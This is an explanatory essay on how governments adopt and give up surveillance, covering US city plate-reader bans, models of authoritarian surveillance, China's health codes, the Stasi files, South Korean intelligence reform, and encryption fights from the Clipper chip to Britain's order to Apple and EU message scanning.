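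Under the new law, the council still approved 500 streetlight cameras with Flock plate readers in 2023, against the advice of the city's privacy board, and approved them again in 2025. Then three council members who had voted yes changed sides, two of them after learning that the police had used the readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. The police said the ordinance allowed this. On 16 November 2026 the council withdrew approval for Flock by seven votes to none and for the streetlight cameras by five to two, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). On the same night it renewed approval for dozens of other police surveillance tools.

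The yearly review led to dozens of approvals and two refusals, both after a scandal. But without the review, opponents would have had to create an occasion for the council to act. The closure was thorough. By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators had lost access, and the city was arranging to delete all data that the police had not already saved as evidence.

Other cities have given less weight to the advice of oversight bodies. Oakland's council approved a Flock contract in December 2025 against the recommendation of the city's privacy commission. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) objected that new purchases would put the city's plate readers, fixed cameras, community video feeds and drones on one company's platform. The board received the master contract on 10 March, eight days before the date of its recommendations, which left little time to study it.

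Compliance with city surveillance laws is uneven, even where staff try to follow them. Meg Young, Michael Katell and Peaks Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance in 2019 and found that city employees sometimes didn't recognise that a tool they were reporting on relied on an algorithm, so the public description left out the part most likely to worry people. New York's weaker law requires only disclosure, and the city's inspector general found in 2022 that the police had met much of that requirement with near-identical boilerplate. Voters can also relax the rules, as San Franciscans did in March 2024 when they approved a measure that lets their police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before submitting a policy for it.

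### Ways round a ban

The easiest way for police to get round a ban on facial recognition is to ask another agency to run the search. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies for at least five searches since the city's ban, none of them successful, and that Austin police had received the results of at least 13 from a neighbouring department. These are small numbers for five years of policing, so the bans greatly reduced use, but police could still turn to other agencies when a case mattered enough to them.

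A city that cancels Flock removes its own cameras and its officers' access to the shared database, but its residents still pass the cameras of the next town. *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026) reports that Tempe switched off 33 licence plate readers, while Breached.Company (2026) puts Flock's national total at around 120,000. Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, argues that each cancellation makes the network less useful to its remaining members. He is right, but far more cities would have to leave before a detective noticed the difference.

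Private cameras fall outside many bans. In New Orleans, the non-profit Project NOLA ran facial recognition on its own network of more than 200 cameras and sent officers live alerts, although the city's 2022 rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the Washington Post exposed the arrangement. Flock also sells cameras to private users, who can keep recording a street after the city stops. City councils also cannot stop federal agencies from buying phone location data from brokers.

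Cities can also switch suppliers and keep the capability. Denver did this in March 2026, when it dropped Flock and gave a plate-reader contract to Axon, the maker of the Taser. Tempe, by contrast, said it would not look for a replacement. Nobody has published a count of how many of the 280 agencies switched and how many stopped, and without one the total overstates how much surveillance has ended.

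A state can overrule its cities. Tennessee abolished Nashville's civilian police oversight board in 2023, and a legislature could do the same to a city's surveillance ban. In 2026, however, Republican governors in two large states sided with Flock's critics. On 28 August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas stopped state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, just before the Texas Tribune reported that one agency had quietly used $30 million from a tax on car insurance to pay for them. Florida barred plate readers from state highways on 31 August. Several Florida sheriffs then gave up the cameras on their own roads, and El Paso and several smaller Texas cities and counties ended their contracts.

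## Do authoritarian governments behave differently?

San Diego's council dropped Flock after hours of complaints from residents. A ruler without competitive elections seldom faces that kind of public pressure, and has more to lose by giving surveillance up. A democratic official who ends a program risks their career if an attack follows, while a dictator who ends one and then misses a conspiracy may lose power, freedom or life. We would therefore expect authoritarian governments to keep surveillance longer than democracies do, whatever it costs taxpayers. But surveillance also has drawbacks for the ruler personally.

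### Why dictators want to know what people think

People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so a dictator can't easily tell a loyal citizen from a frightened one. Augusto Pinochet of Chile was confident of winning a 1988 referendum on extending his rule, but he lost (Dragu and Lupu, 2020, *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*).

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, the political scientist Xu argues that surveillance also saves a dictator money. A government that can't identify its radical opponents has to buy goodwill from everyone, through welfare, farm support and public services, so that moderate critics won't join them. Once the police can identify the radicals, they can detain or intimidate them, which is cheaper. A ruler who gave up surveillance would therefore have to spend more on the rest of the population.

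Surveillance also provokes a weaker foreign response than violence does. In March 2011 Zimbabwe's government arrested opposition organisers before a planned march, which never took place, and the United States only expressed concern. The United States imposed new sanctions after Zimbabwean soldiers fired on crowds in August 2018. In *Surveillance of Repression*, Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025) built monthly indices of how much governments around the world prevented protest and how much they visibly suppressed it from 2010 to 2019. Only suppression predicted sanctions. When higher export prices gave governments more revenue, they did more to prevent protest but no more to suppress it. The prevention index covers closed squares as well as spying, so it doesn't measure surveillance alone, but the pattern suggests that foreign pressure may push rulers towards quieter methods.

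### The cost of depending on security agents

A ruler needs other people to carry out surveillance, and those people can demand a share of power or steal. *Preventive Repression* (2018), by Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski, formally models this dependence.

The ruler has resources worth 1. He gives a security service an amount k and promises it a share s of the remaining 1 − k. The service can spend k on protecting him or divert some of it. His chance of survival equals the amount it spends on protection, and neither side gets anything if he falls. If the officers obeyed, he would pay them no share and choose k to maximise k(1 − k). That gives k = 1/2, so he would survive half the time.

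Suppose the officers can use diverted money to gain political influence, and each unit they divert raises their share by the same amount. They stay honest only if s is at least k, so a ruler who spends more on security must also give away a larger share of everything else. He maximises k(1 − k)² by choosing k = 1/3, and his chance of survival falls to one in three.

Corruption can be worse for the ruler. Each unit of the budget is worth g to the officers if they steal it and 1 − k if they spend it on influence, or 2/3 when k is 1/3. If g is below 2/3, they have no reason to steal and nothing changes. If g is higher, the ruler has to cut the budget to make theft less attractive, and Dragu and Przeworski show in their appendix that his chance of survival drops to one in four when g is 1. The officers lose too, because they work for a regime that is more likely to fall.

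In this model the ruler always deters theft completely, which real rulers do not manage. But the model explains why a dictator who doesn't care about privacy might still cut back a security service. It also suggests why dictators like digital systems, which need fewer officers.

### Technology that helps both sides

Phones and the internet also help opponents to organise. Dragu and Lupu's model is a game in which the government chooses how hard to work at preventing opposition while an opposition group chooses how hard to work at mobilising people. More effort raises each side's chance of success, but each extra unit of effort is harder than the last and raises that chance by the same amount or less. Better technology makes effort easier for both sides.

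In the worked example, prevention succeeds with probability r. If it fails, mobilisation brings the government down with probability m. Effort reduces the government's payoff by r²/(2t) and the opposition's by m²/(2t), where t is the level of technology. The government's best choice is r = t × m, so it works harder when it expects more opposition. The opposition's best choice is m = t × (1 − r), so it works less when it expects more prevention. Solving the two equations gives r = t²/(1 + t²) and m = t/(1 + t²).

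| Technology (t) | Prevention succeeds | Mobilisation succeeds if prevention fails | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

At low levels of technology, improvements endanger the government. Beyond about 0.58 they protect it, because the opposition can hardly get started.

The exact turning point depends on the functions chosen, but throughout the model better technology always leads to more preventive repression. This is true even if the technology helps only the opposition, because the government responds to the greater threat. The opposition's effort can rise, but it falls when extra prevention discourages the opposition more than easier organising encourages it. If a technology helps only the government, the government's risk of downfall always declines, so a ruler who can choose will allow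 cameras and block encrypted chat.

In Dragu and Lupu's model, a regime does less to stop protests from forming when prevention becomes more costly. They suggest that effective legal limits would reduce prevention in this way and increase open dissent. Such limits are unlikely to be effective where the ruler controls the courts. They also warn that violence against protesters may fall because the regime has become better at preventing protests.

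### What surveillance changed in Chinese counties

Xu used China's Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security began in 1998, to test the claim that surveillance leads governments to replace welfare with arrests. The project's first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, stations and internet cafes. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. A later phase added street cameras.

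Places received the systems at different times, so Xu could use difference-in-differences. If police spending rose by 20 percent in counties with the new system and by 12 percent over the same years in counties without it, the estimated effect would be 8 percentage points. This estimate assumes that spending in the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the system.

By 2005, about 40 of China's prefectures, the level of government above counties, had finished the first phase, and roughly 280 had not. Counties in the early group then spent an estimated 11.6 percent more on public security than they otherwise would have. A second method, which accounts for the previous year's spending, gave an estimate of 3.6 percent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

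To study the cameras, Xu compared 660 pilot counties with other counties between 2006 and 2017, using a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners. After the cameras were introduced, pilot counties had about 0.1 more detentions each per year, compared with an average of 0.13. Across all the pilot counties, that is roughly 60 more known detentions a year. The list certainly misses many cases.

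In counties that got surveillance systems early, welfare spending grew more slowly and was about 31 million yuan per county lower than expected. Agricultural spending was about 10 million yuan lower, while security spending was about 29 million yuan higher. Because the shortfall was larger than the increase in security spending, Xu argues that officials were not just moving funds to pay for the police, but also had less need for public goodwill.

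The spending data stop in 2007, only two years after the first phase. Prefectures that finished early may also have already cared more about security, though this is less worrying because early and late finishers had followed similar trends beforehand. Spending is also a doubtful measure of repression. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski 2024) shows in another model that a corrupt service can cost more and achieve less. Arrests are therefore better evidence, but the gap in arrests had closed by 2017, and Xu can't tell whether the police had run out of dissidents to detain or people had learned to hide.

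### When surveillance provokes protest

Evidence from communist Poland suggests that surveillance can make people angrier, whereas in Dragu and Lupu's game it only frightens them. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2021) matched secret police records from the region of Upper Silesia to 276 strikes by the Solidarity trade union movement between 1980 and 1986. An additional secret police officer in a municipality was associated with 0.16 standard deviations more protests, after allowing for fixed differences between places and nationwide changes from year to year. Sabotage, measured by how little people produced on Saturday shifts that were voluntary in name only, was lower where there were more officers.

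The government may simply have sent officers to places where it expected trouble, so Hager and Krakowski used the secret police's recruitment of Catholic priests in the early years of communist rule. The Church had sent most of these priests to their parishes before the recruitment began and did not know which of them would give in to blackmail, so it was close to chance whether a town had a recruited priest. These priests helped to find more informants, and the surveillance that arose this way was also associated with more protest and less sabotage. This method works only if the priests affected protest solely through surveillance, but a congregation might have protested out of anger at the betrayal itself.

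Dissidents' testimonies suggest two reasons why surveillance can lead to protest. It made people angry, and it made them suspect one another, so joining a protest became a way to prove they were not informers. One dissident went on a public hunger strike to clear his name. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong reaches a related theoretical conclusion, that surveillance can help citizens coordinate because protest becomes a way to get the government's attention.

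Other studies, however, suggest that surveillance deters dissent. *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024) covers 111 non-democratic countries between 1962 and 2010 and finds less protest when a secret police force existed. In a survey experiment in Kazakhstan, *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) finds that people who believed the state was watching expressed fewer political views. Both sets of findings can be true, since having a secret police force may deter most people most of the time, while adding officers in a town that already has a strong opposition movement may mainly add to its grievances. A ruler would then have reason to reduce surveillance in some places, but not to abolish it.

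### False alarms and red codes

Automated surveillance creates a different kind of grievance. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that any system for predicting who is dangerous needs a threshold, and that every threshold hurts the ruler. The government punishes innocent people if the threshold is low and misses real opponents if it is high.

The rarity of real opponents makes this worse. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are threats, and is right 99 percent of the time about everyone. It will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. Police can check every name, which takes away the speed that made the system attractive, or they can act on the list unchecked and make enemies. Better software would shorten the list, but citizens change their slang and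 habits to avoid detection, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at finding a particular person whose photograph the police already have. That is much of what a secret police force wants to do. False alarms also do the ruler little harm if innocent people have no way to complain, so the argument is strongest where mistakes affect a large part of the population at once.

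During the Covid pandemic, China gave people a green, yellow or red health code on their phones that determined whether they could travel or enter a building. In 2022, after rural banks froze customers' savings, officials in Henan province turned the codes of more than 1,300 customers red to stop them from travelling to protest. This caused an outcry, and the city of Zhengzhou punished five officials. That November, people in many cities protested against the Covid controls, and on 7 December the government dropped most of them. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". Police detained some of the protesters as the government loosened the rules.

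### The end of China's travel code

China's provinces and cities ran the health codes, while a separate national service, the travel code, used phone-mast records to show which cities a person had recently visited. The travel code shut down on 13 December 2022, and the country's three state-owned phone companies promised to delete its data. This is a rare case of an authoritarian government closing a surveillance system that nearly everyone in the country had to use.

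Public anger and economic strain both contributed, as did the Omicron variant, which spread so easily that tracing people's journeys no longer contained it. The travel code had therefore lost its official purpose, and officials could close it without admitting that it had been wrong. DHS used similar reasoning when it suspended NSEERS.

Local governments handled the health codes differently. The city of Wuxi destroyed more than a billion Covid records in March 2023, with auditors and a notary present. Guangdong province shut down several functions of its code and said it would delete the related data. Shanghai kept its code and uses it as a general pass for public services, including transport. Nobody independent of the state can check how much data other places kept.

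The Chinese government gave up little of its underlying surveillance capability. Phone companies still record which masts a phone uses, because they need to route calls, and the law requires customers to register under their real names. The police databases and street cameras that Xu studied predated the pandemic and continued after it. The main loss was the checkpoint at the door of every shop and station, which had let officials confine a person by changing the colour of their health code.

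### The Stasi and its files

Choulis and colleagues found a hint that a new regime tends to abolish the secret police it inherits. The clearest example is East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, which in 1989 had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million people.

The East German government first tried to replace the Stasi. On 17 November 1989, eight days after the Berlin Wall opened, it renamed the agency the Office for National Security and planned to make it smaller. Officers began to destroy files. On 4 December citizens in Erfurt occupied the local office to stop them, and people in other towns did the same. The government then proposed two new services, one domestic and one foreign. Opposition groups objected, and in January 1990 the prime minister, Hans Modrow, dropped the plan for a domestic service. Three days later a crowd broke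 into the Berlin headquarters.

The Stasi's size had not saved the East German regime, and Stasi staff could not rely on anyone to protect them. Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, and by October 1990 East Germany no longer existed. In Russia, by contrast, the state survived. The Soviet security service, the KGB, broke up in 1991, but its domestic branches kept many of their staff and buildings and became today's FSB.

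About 111 kilometres of Stasi files survived the agency, along with some 16,000 sacks of torn paper. Many politicians in both German states wanted to lock the files away, because the files held secrets about millions of people that could be used for blackmail or revenge. Activists occupied the old headquarters again in September 1990 and went on hunger strike to keep the files accessible to the people they described. A law of December 1991 let people read their own files, allowed checks on public employees and generally barred intelligence agencies from using information about the Stasi's victims. People have since made more than three million applications to see personal files.

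The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch got permission to dissolve itself and destroyed most of its records. But the CIA had obtained microfilm of the branch's index of agents, and it gave Germany copies between 2000 and 2003.

West Germany's domestic intelligence service extended its work to the east after unification, so the state still watched suspected extremists there. The Stasi's closure is nonetheless one of the most complete on record because its mass informing ended, but that took the collapse of East Germany.

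### South Korea's slow reform

South Korea's state survived the end of dictatorship, but its intelligence service kept some of its old powers for more than 36 years afterward. The military government of Park Chung-hee created the Korean Central Intelligence Agency in 1961, and the agency spied on, abducted and tortured his opponents. Mass protests won direct presidential elections in 1987. The renamed agency could still gather domestic intelligence and investigate people under the National Security Act, which outlaws support for North Korea. Legislators removed part of the investigative power in 1994, but the ruling party restored it in December 1996 at a dawn session without the opposition.

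Elections did not stop the abuses in South Korea. Before the 2012 presidential election, officers of the renamed National Intelligence Service posted online comments attacking liberal politicians, and the courts later jailed its former director, Won Sei-hoon. In December 2020 President Moon Jae-in's party used its large majority to remove domestic security intelligence from the service's duties and transfer its criminal investigations to the police. The transfer took effect on 1 January 2024, after a three-year delay.

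The reform was meant to stop one secret organisation from both collecting information on citizens and building criminal cases against them. The police took over the investigations, and conservatives complained that they lacked the experience to catch North Korean spies. The threat from the North had given successive governments both a good reason and a convenient excuse to keep the old arrangement.

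The reform was tested early, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024. Hong Jang-won, the service's first deputy director, testified that Yoon had phoned, told him to help round up politicians, and promised to give the service its investigative power back. Yoon denied ordering any arrests. Hong did not carry out the order he described, and within hours legislators voted to end martial law. If Hong's account is right, Yoon thought the lost power was valuable enough to offer as a reward.

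### Would digital surveillance make democracy harder to restore?

Poland, East Germany and South Korea all became democratic despite powerful secret services, but David Karpa and Michael Rochlitz fear that digital surveillance could make such transitions rarer. They apply the idea of a ratchet to hybrid regimes, which are partly democratic, and to countries that swing between more and less authoritarian government. Karpa writes in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* that surveillance equipment lets a government move quickly to harsher rule, and then makes it harder to return to democracy because the government can identify and intimidate protesters. A fairly liberal government may build the system for ordinary policing and leave it to a more authoritarian successor.

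Public opinion could restrain government surveillance. In *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, Karpa and Rochlitz (2024) ran survey experiments in Russia, Turkey, Germany, Estonia and the United States about a hypothetical government platform that combined facial recognition, video and official databases to identify and prosecute lawbreakers. Telling people how a government could misuse such tools reduced support in all five countries, whether autocracy, hybrid regime or democracy. About 41 percent of Americans who learned that the platform could identify people at unauthorised protests still approved of it, the lowest share in the five countries. Approval was 33 percent among Americans under 30 and 51 percent among those over 60.

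The experiments suggest that people in autocracies dislike political surveillance about as much as people elsewhere do, though some respondents in Russia may have been too cautious to answer honestly. But support fell because the researchers told people about the misuse, and a government that controls the news can avoid telling them. Karpa and Rochlitz found 78 percent approval for government by algorithm in a 2025 survey in Kazakhstan.

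The evidence for the ratchet is thin because few countries have tried to leave a highly digital autocracy. Bangladesh's government fell to mass protests in August 2024 even though it had a national centre for intercepting phone and internet traffic, so such equipment does not guarantee a regime's survival. Older transitions may still be a poor guide to leaving a digital autocracy. The communist services depended on huge numbers of people, who could hesitate, leak or go home when they thought the regime was finished. Fewer people run a digital system, so fewer can refuse. Its records are also easier to copy. East Germans saved the Stasi's files by occupying the buildings that held them, but a new democratic government that inherits linked databases may never know who else has the data.

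## Does encryption make governments give up interception?

Dictators can block encrypted chat apps, as China blocks WhatsApp and Signal. Democracies have mostly allowed these apps, even though encryption can prevent police from reading the messages they intercept. Encryption is a good test of how governments respond when technology makes surveillance harder. Since 1993, American and European governments have dropped several plans for reading encrypted messages, but each time they have looked for another way to read them.

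### How end-to-end encryption works

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. An ordinary email service encrypts messages on their way to its servers, so someone tapping the cable gets gibberish, but the company can still read them. This kind of encryption spread quickly after the Snowden disclosures. It led governments to rely less on tapping cables and more on companies, which they can compel to hand over messages under laws such as Section 702.

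End-to-end encryption removes the company's access too, because only the sender's and recipient's phones have the key. The phones can agree on a key even though every message between them passes through the company. Suppose Ana and Ben use an app that publishes the numbers 5 and 23. Ana's phone picks a private number, 6, raises 5 to the power of 6, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 8. Ben's phone does the same with 15 and gets 19. The phones exchange the 8 and the 19 through the company. Ana's phone then raises 19 to the power of 6, and Ben's raises 8 to the power of 15. Both results leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 23, and this becomes the shared secret.

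The company has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19, but neither private number. With numbers this small, it could try every possibility instantly, but real apps use a more elaborate version with numbers so large that no existing computer could work backwards to the private numbers. Apps such as Signal also change keys constantly and delete the old ones. If a judge orders the company to hand over a message, it can provide only scrambled text. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* notes that officials call this "warrant-proof" encryption.

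### What encryption leaves exposed

End-to-end encryption hides what people say but usually not whom they talk to. An FBI guide from January 2021, which a transparency group obtained, listed what each messaging service could provide. WhatsApp could report the sender and recipient of a target's messages every 15 minutes. Signal could provide only the dates when someone registered and last used the service, because it was designed to keep fewer records.

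Backups are another weakness. Apple's iMessage is end-to-end encrypted, but by default a phone's online backup includes a key to its stored messages, and Apple can open the backup. Police can also get messages from the phone itself, where the owner has to be able to read them. The research group Upturn found in 2020 that more than 2,000 American police agencies had bought tools for extracting data from phones.

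The company also tells each phone which keys belong to which person. In 2018, two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that a company could secretly add a police officer to a conversation as an extra participant. The messages would still be encrypted, but the officer could read them. Security researchers objected that users could then never trust the app to tell them who was in a conversation, and no company is known to have adopted the idea.

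### The Clipper chip and export controls

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls while still letting police intercept them. With each call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Two government agencies each held half of the chip's key. Police with a court order could collect both halves, decrypt the block and listen.

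The scheme depended on each chip sending a genuine block, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to fake one. The receiving chip checked the block with a code that had only 65,536 possible values. On the equipment Blaze tested, a user trying random blocks could expect to find one that passed the check after about 42 minutes. The two callers would then have strong encryption that the police could not open.

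Few people wanted the chip in any case. The standard was voluntary, and foreign customers had no reason to buy telephones whose keys the US government held. The FBI bought about 9,000 of the devices to help start a market. In a 1994 poll for *Time* and CNN, 80 percent of Americans opposed the plan. That July the administration began to retreat. For several years it promoted softer versions in which private companies would hold the keys, but none was widely adopted.

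The government had more success for a while with export controls. Until 1996 American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and companies could easily export only products with short keys, usually 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, found such a key in eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers. Each additional bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken him about 300 trillion trillion times as long.

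The export controls hurt American software companies without keeping strong encryption from foreigners, who could download it or buy it from other countries. More than half the members of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to relax the rules, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the government's limits on publishing encryption code violated free speech. In January 2000 the administration let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single review.

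This is a clearer case of giving up than most closures of surveillance programs. The government lost a real advantage, and Congress has never brought the old limits back. The limits were costly to an industry with money and lobbyists, while their benefits to intelligence were secret and shrinking. But many web servers still supported the weak, short keys of the 1990s after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick those servers into using them.

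The NSA did not give up either. According to documents that Snowden disclosed, by 2013 it was spending about $250 million a year on persuading companies to make their products easier to break and on covertly influencing their designs. It had also promoted a random-number generator that many experts believe contained a back door, and the US standards agency withdrew it in 2014. Clipper's critics had been able to read and test the proposal they defeated, but its successor was secret, so for years they could not examine it.

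### Phone networks that have to stay tappable

New digital exchanges and services such as call forwarding were making ordinary telephones harder to wiretap, so Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994. The act required phone companies to build networks that police could tap with a court order, and it set aside $500 million for upgrading old equipment. In 2005, regulators extended the requirement to broadband and many internet phone services.

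A government can respond to rising surveillance costs by making others pay, as the United States did with CALEA, which left telephone companies with most of the continuing expense. But the law exempted "information services", the category that covers messaging apps, and did not require carriers to decrypt a customer's messages unless they had supplied the encryption and had the keys. The FBI sought a broader law from about 2010, but in 2015 the Obama administration decided not to ask Congress for one.

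Intruders can exploit the interception systems built into phone networks. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders turned on the interception software in Vodafone's Greek exchanges and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several US phone companies, and the hackers reportedly reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. A few weeks later, federal cybersecurity officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging, whose effects the FBI had complained about for more than a decade.

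### How often encryption blocks a wiretap

Every year the federal judiciary reports how many wiretaps judges authorised for criminal investigations and how many encountered encryption. The Mercatus Center (2016), a research centre that favours free markets, compiled the early figures, and The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016) covers 2015. The recent figures come from U.S. Courts reports. The table leaves out cases in which police broke the encryption.

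| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Wiretaps with encryption police could not break | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | 32,539 | 15 | 0.05% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | about 2,290 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 486 | 28% |

WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for its billion users in April 2016, with a clear effect on wiretapping. In 2015, officials were warning about encryption, but the problem hardly appeared in their own statistics. A decade later, encryption blocked at least part of more than a quarter of wiretaps.

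Encryption's true effect could be larger. In 2015 Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, said that agents who expected encryption did not apply for a wiretap, according to The Intercept's *FBI keeps telling purely theoretical encryption horror stories* (2015). The number of wiretaps has since fallen by more than half, which fits her account. But police may also prefer location records and phone extraction, which take less work than listening to calls for weeks, and the reports do not record why they did not apply for a wiretap.

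Missing reports from prosecutors also make the percentages too low. For 2024, the U.S. Courts had no data from prosecutors on 558 wiretaps, and leaving those out raises the share from 23 to about 31 percent. Prosecutors also fill in the form in different ways, according to a Federal Judicial Center study quoted by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder. An encrypted app on a suspect's phone does not make the whole wiretap worthless, because the same order can capture ordinary calls and texts. The reports do not include the number of cases that collapsed.

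Officials have exaggerated the problem at least once. The FBI repeatedly said it had been unable to open 7,775 locked phones in 2017. In 2018 it admitted it had counted many of them more than once, and the Washington Post reported that the real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Dragu's argument that an agency will ask for weaker privacy protections whether or not it needs them applies here. But the wiretap figures are harder to dismiss because they come from courts and prosecutors across the country.

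### Britain's order to Apple

In late 2022 Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys for most of a user's iCloud data on the user's devices. Apple can then no longer read the user's backups and photos, though it can still read email, contacts and calendars. The British government responded with a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. The Washington Post revealed the order in February 2025, and Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain the same month.

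American pressure narrowed the order but did not end it. President Trump compared it to something people hear about in China. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, expressed "grave concern" about it and announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to back down. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article on anoni.net, Britain reportedly withdrew the first notice but then issued a second, reported by the Financial Times, that probably covers only British users.

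For nearly two years ministers refused to say whether any notice existed. In the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), published on 19 November, three judges confirmed that the government had given Apple one. Ministers had argued that even confirming this would harm national security. The judges thought it would tell criminals and hostile states almost nothing new, since officials had apparently authorised briefings to newspapers. A hearing on whether the notice is lawful should take place in the first half of 2027, though the tribunal could still keep much of the evidence secret.

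*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports the government's statement that Apple had helped police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". On this view, the notice only preserves an existing capability. Apple says that it has never built a back door and never will. Both statements can be true, because Apple seems to have complied by withdrawing the protection rather than breaking it. People in Britain who already use the protection will eventually have to turn it off, but by late November Apple had not set a deadline.

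So far Britain has kept access to most of its residents' backups and has faced only legal fees and a quarrel with an ally. The loss of security falls on users, including the many who have never been suspected of anything. Few users had turned on the setting or knew it existed, which may be why the order has not caused a scandal as large as the one over the digital ID plan.

### Scanning private messages in the European Union

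In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities require messaging companies to search all their users' messages for images of child sexual abuse and for adults trying to groom children. Critics call the plan "Chat Control". Encrypted services could comply only through client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks a message before encrypting it or after decrypting it. To find known images, the software computes a digital fingerprint of each picture and compares it with those of images that investigators have already confirmed.

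Supporters say fingerprint matching reveals nothing about innocent pictures. A group of prominent cryptographers argued in 2021 that scanning on every phone amounts to bulk interception, because it searches people nobody suspects. Users also can't check which images are on the list, so a government could add political ones. Grooming and new images are harder to detect than known images because software has to judge what a message means, and it will sometimes flag innocent people.

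The supporters can point to a real loss. In 2024, the first full year after Meta began encrypting Messenger by default, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of online child sexual exploitation in the United States, recorded about 7 million fewer incidents than in 2023. Meta accounted for nearly all of the fall. Many reports concern copies of the same images and lead to no arrest, so the figure overstates the number of lost cases. But some of the missing reports would have led police to children who were still in danger.

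The EU's institutions have moved away from the Commission's plan. Member states now want to let companies scan voluntarily, while the European Parliament wants compulsory searches only of particular suspects. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reported from leaked documents that by late May 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the law. He also reported that the member states' legal advisers consider it unlawful to scan everyone's private messages.

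Voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages has survived a lapse, as Section 702 did. Its temporary legal basis expired in April 2026, but some large technology companies kept scanning. In July the EU approved a new temporary law that lasts until April 2028. Encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

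That exemption was under threat again by December. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, described a leaked proposal to remove the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The proposal came from Ireland, which was chairing the member states' negotiations. The German Bar Association warned that the change would allow companies to scan messages on people's phones. The seventh round of talks ended without a deal on 8 December, BRF's *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch* reported the next day.

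European governments have therefore backed away from a power they had sought but never held, much as British ministers dropped a digital ID before anyone carried one. At least nine member states still want companies to be free to search for new abuse images and grooming as well as known images, according to a German diplomatic cable described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Most of the capability to scan unencrypted messages will continue whichever side wins.

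### Hacking the device

Police and spies can get around encryption by breaking into the phone, where messages are readable. They exploit a software flaw to install spyware, which copies messages, reads stored files and can turn on the microphone. Some agencies build their own spyware and many others buy it. The best-known product, Pegasus from the Israeli company NSO Group, can infect some phones without the owner doing anything.

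Several computer scientists, including Blaze, argued in 2014 that lawful hacking was better than extending CALEA to the internet, because it uses existing flaws and doesn't create new ones that affect everyone else. Hacking also costs money for each target, which should force agencies to choose targets carefully. According to an NSO price list that The New York Times published in 2016, installation cost $500,000, spying on ten iPhones cost another $650,000, and a hundred additional targets cost $800,000.

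| Phones | Total price | Price per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.15 million | $115,000 |
| 110 | $1.95 million | about $17,700 |

At the lower price, infecting every phone in a country of 60 million people would cost about $1 trillion, so Pegasus could not replace tapping cables. But a large intelligence agency could afford the $177 million needed to spy on 10,000 people, so the price does little to protect a few thousand journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians. The lower price is also less than half the average cost of an American wiretap at the time, which was about $42,000.

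In Poland, hacking was narrower than bulk interception but a good deal worse for one target, Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's campaign in the 2019 election. The country's prosecutor general said in 2024 that the previous government's agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022, out of a population of 38 million. Some of the targets were suspected criminals.

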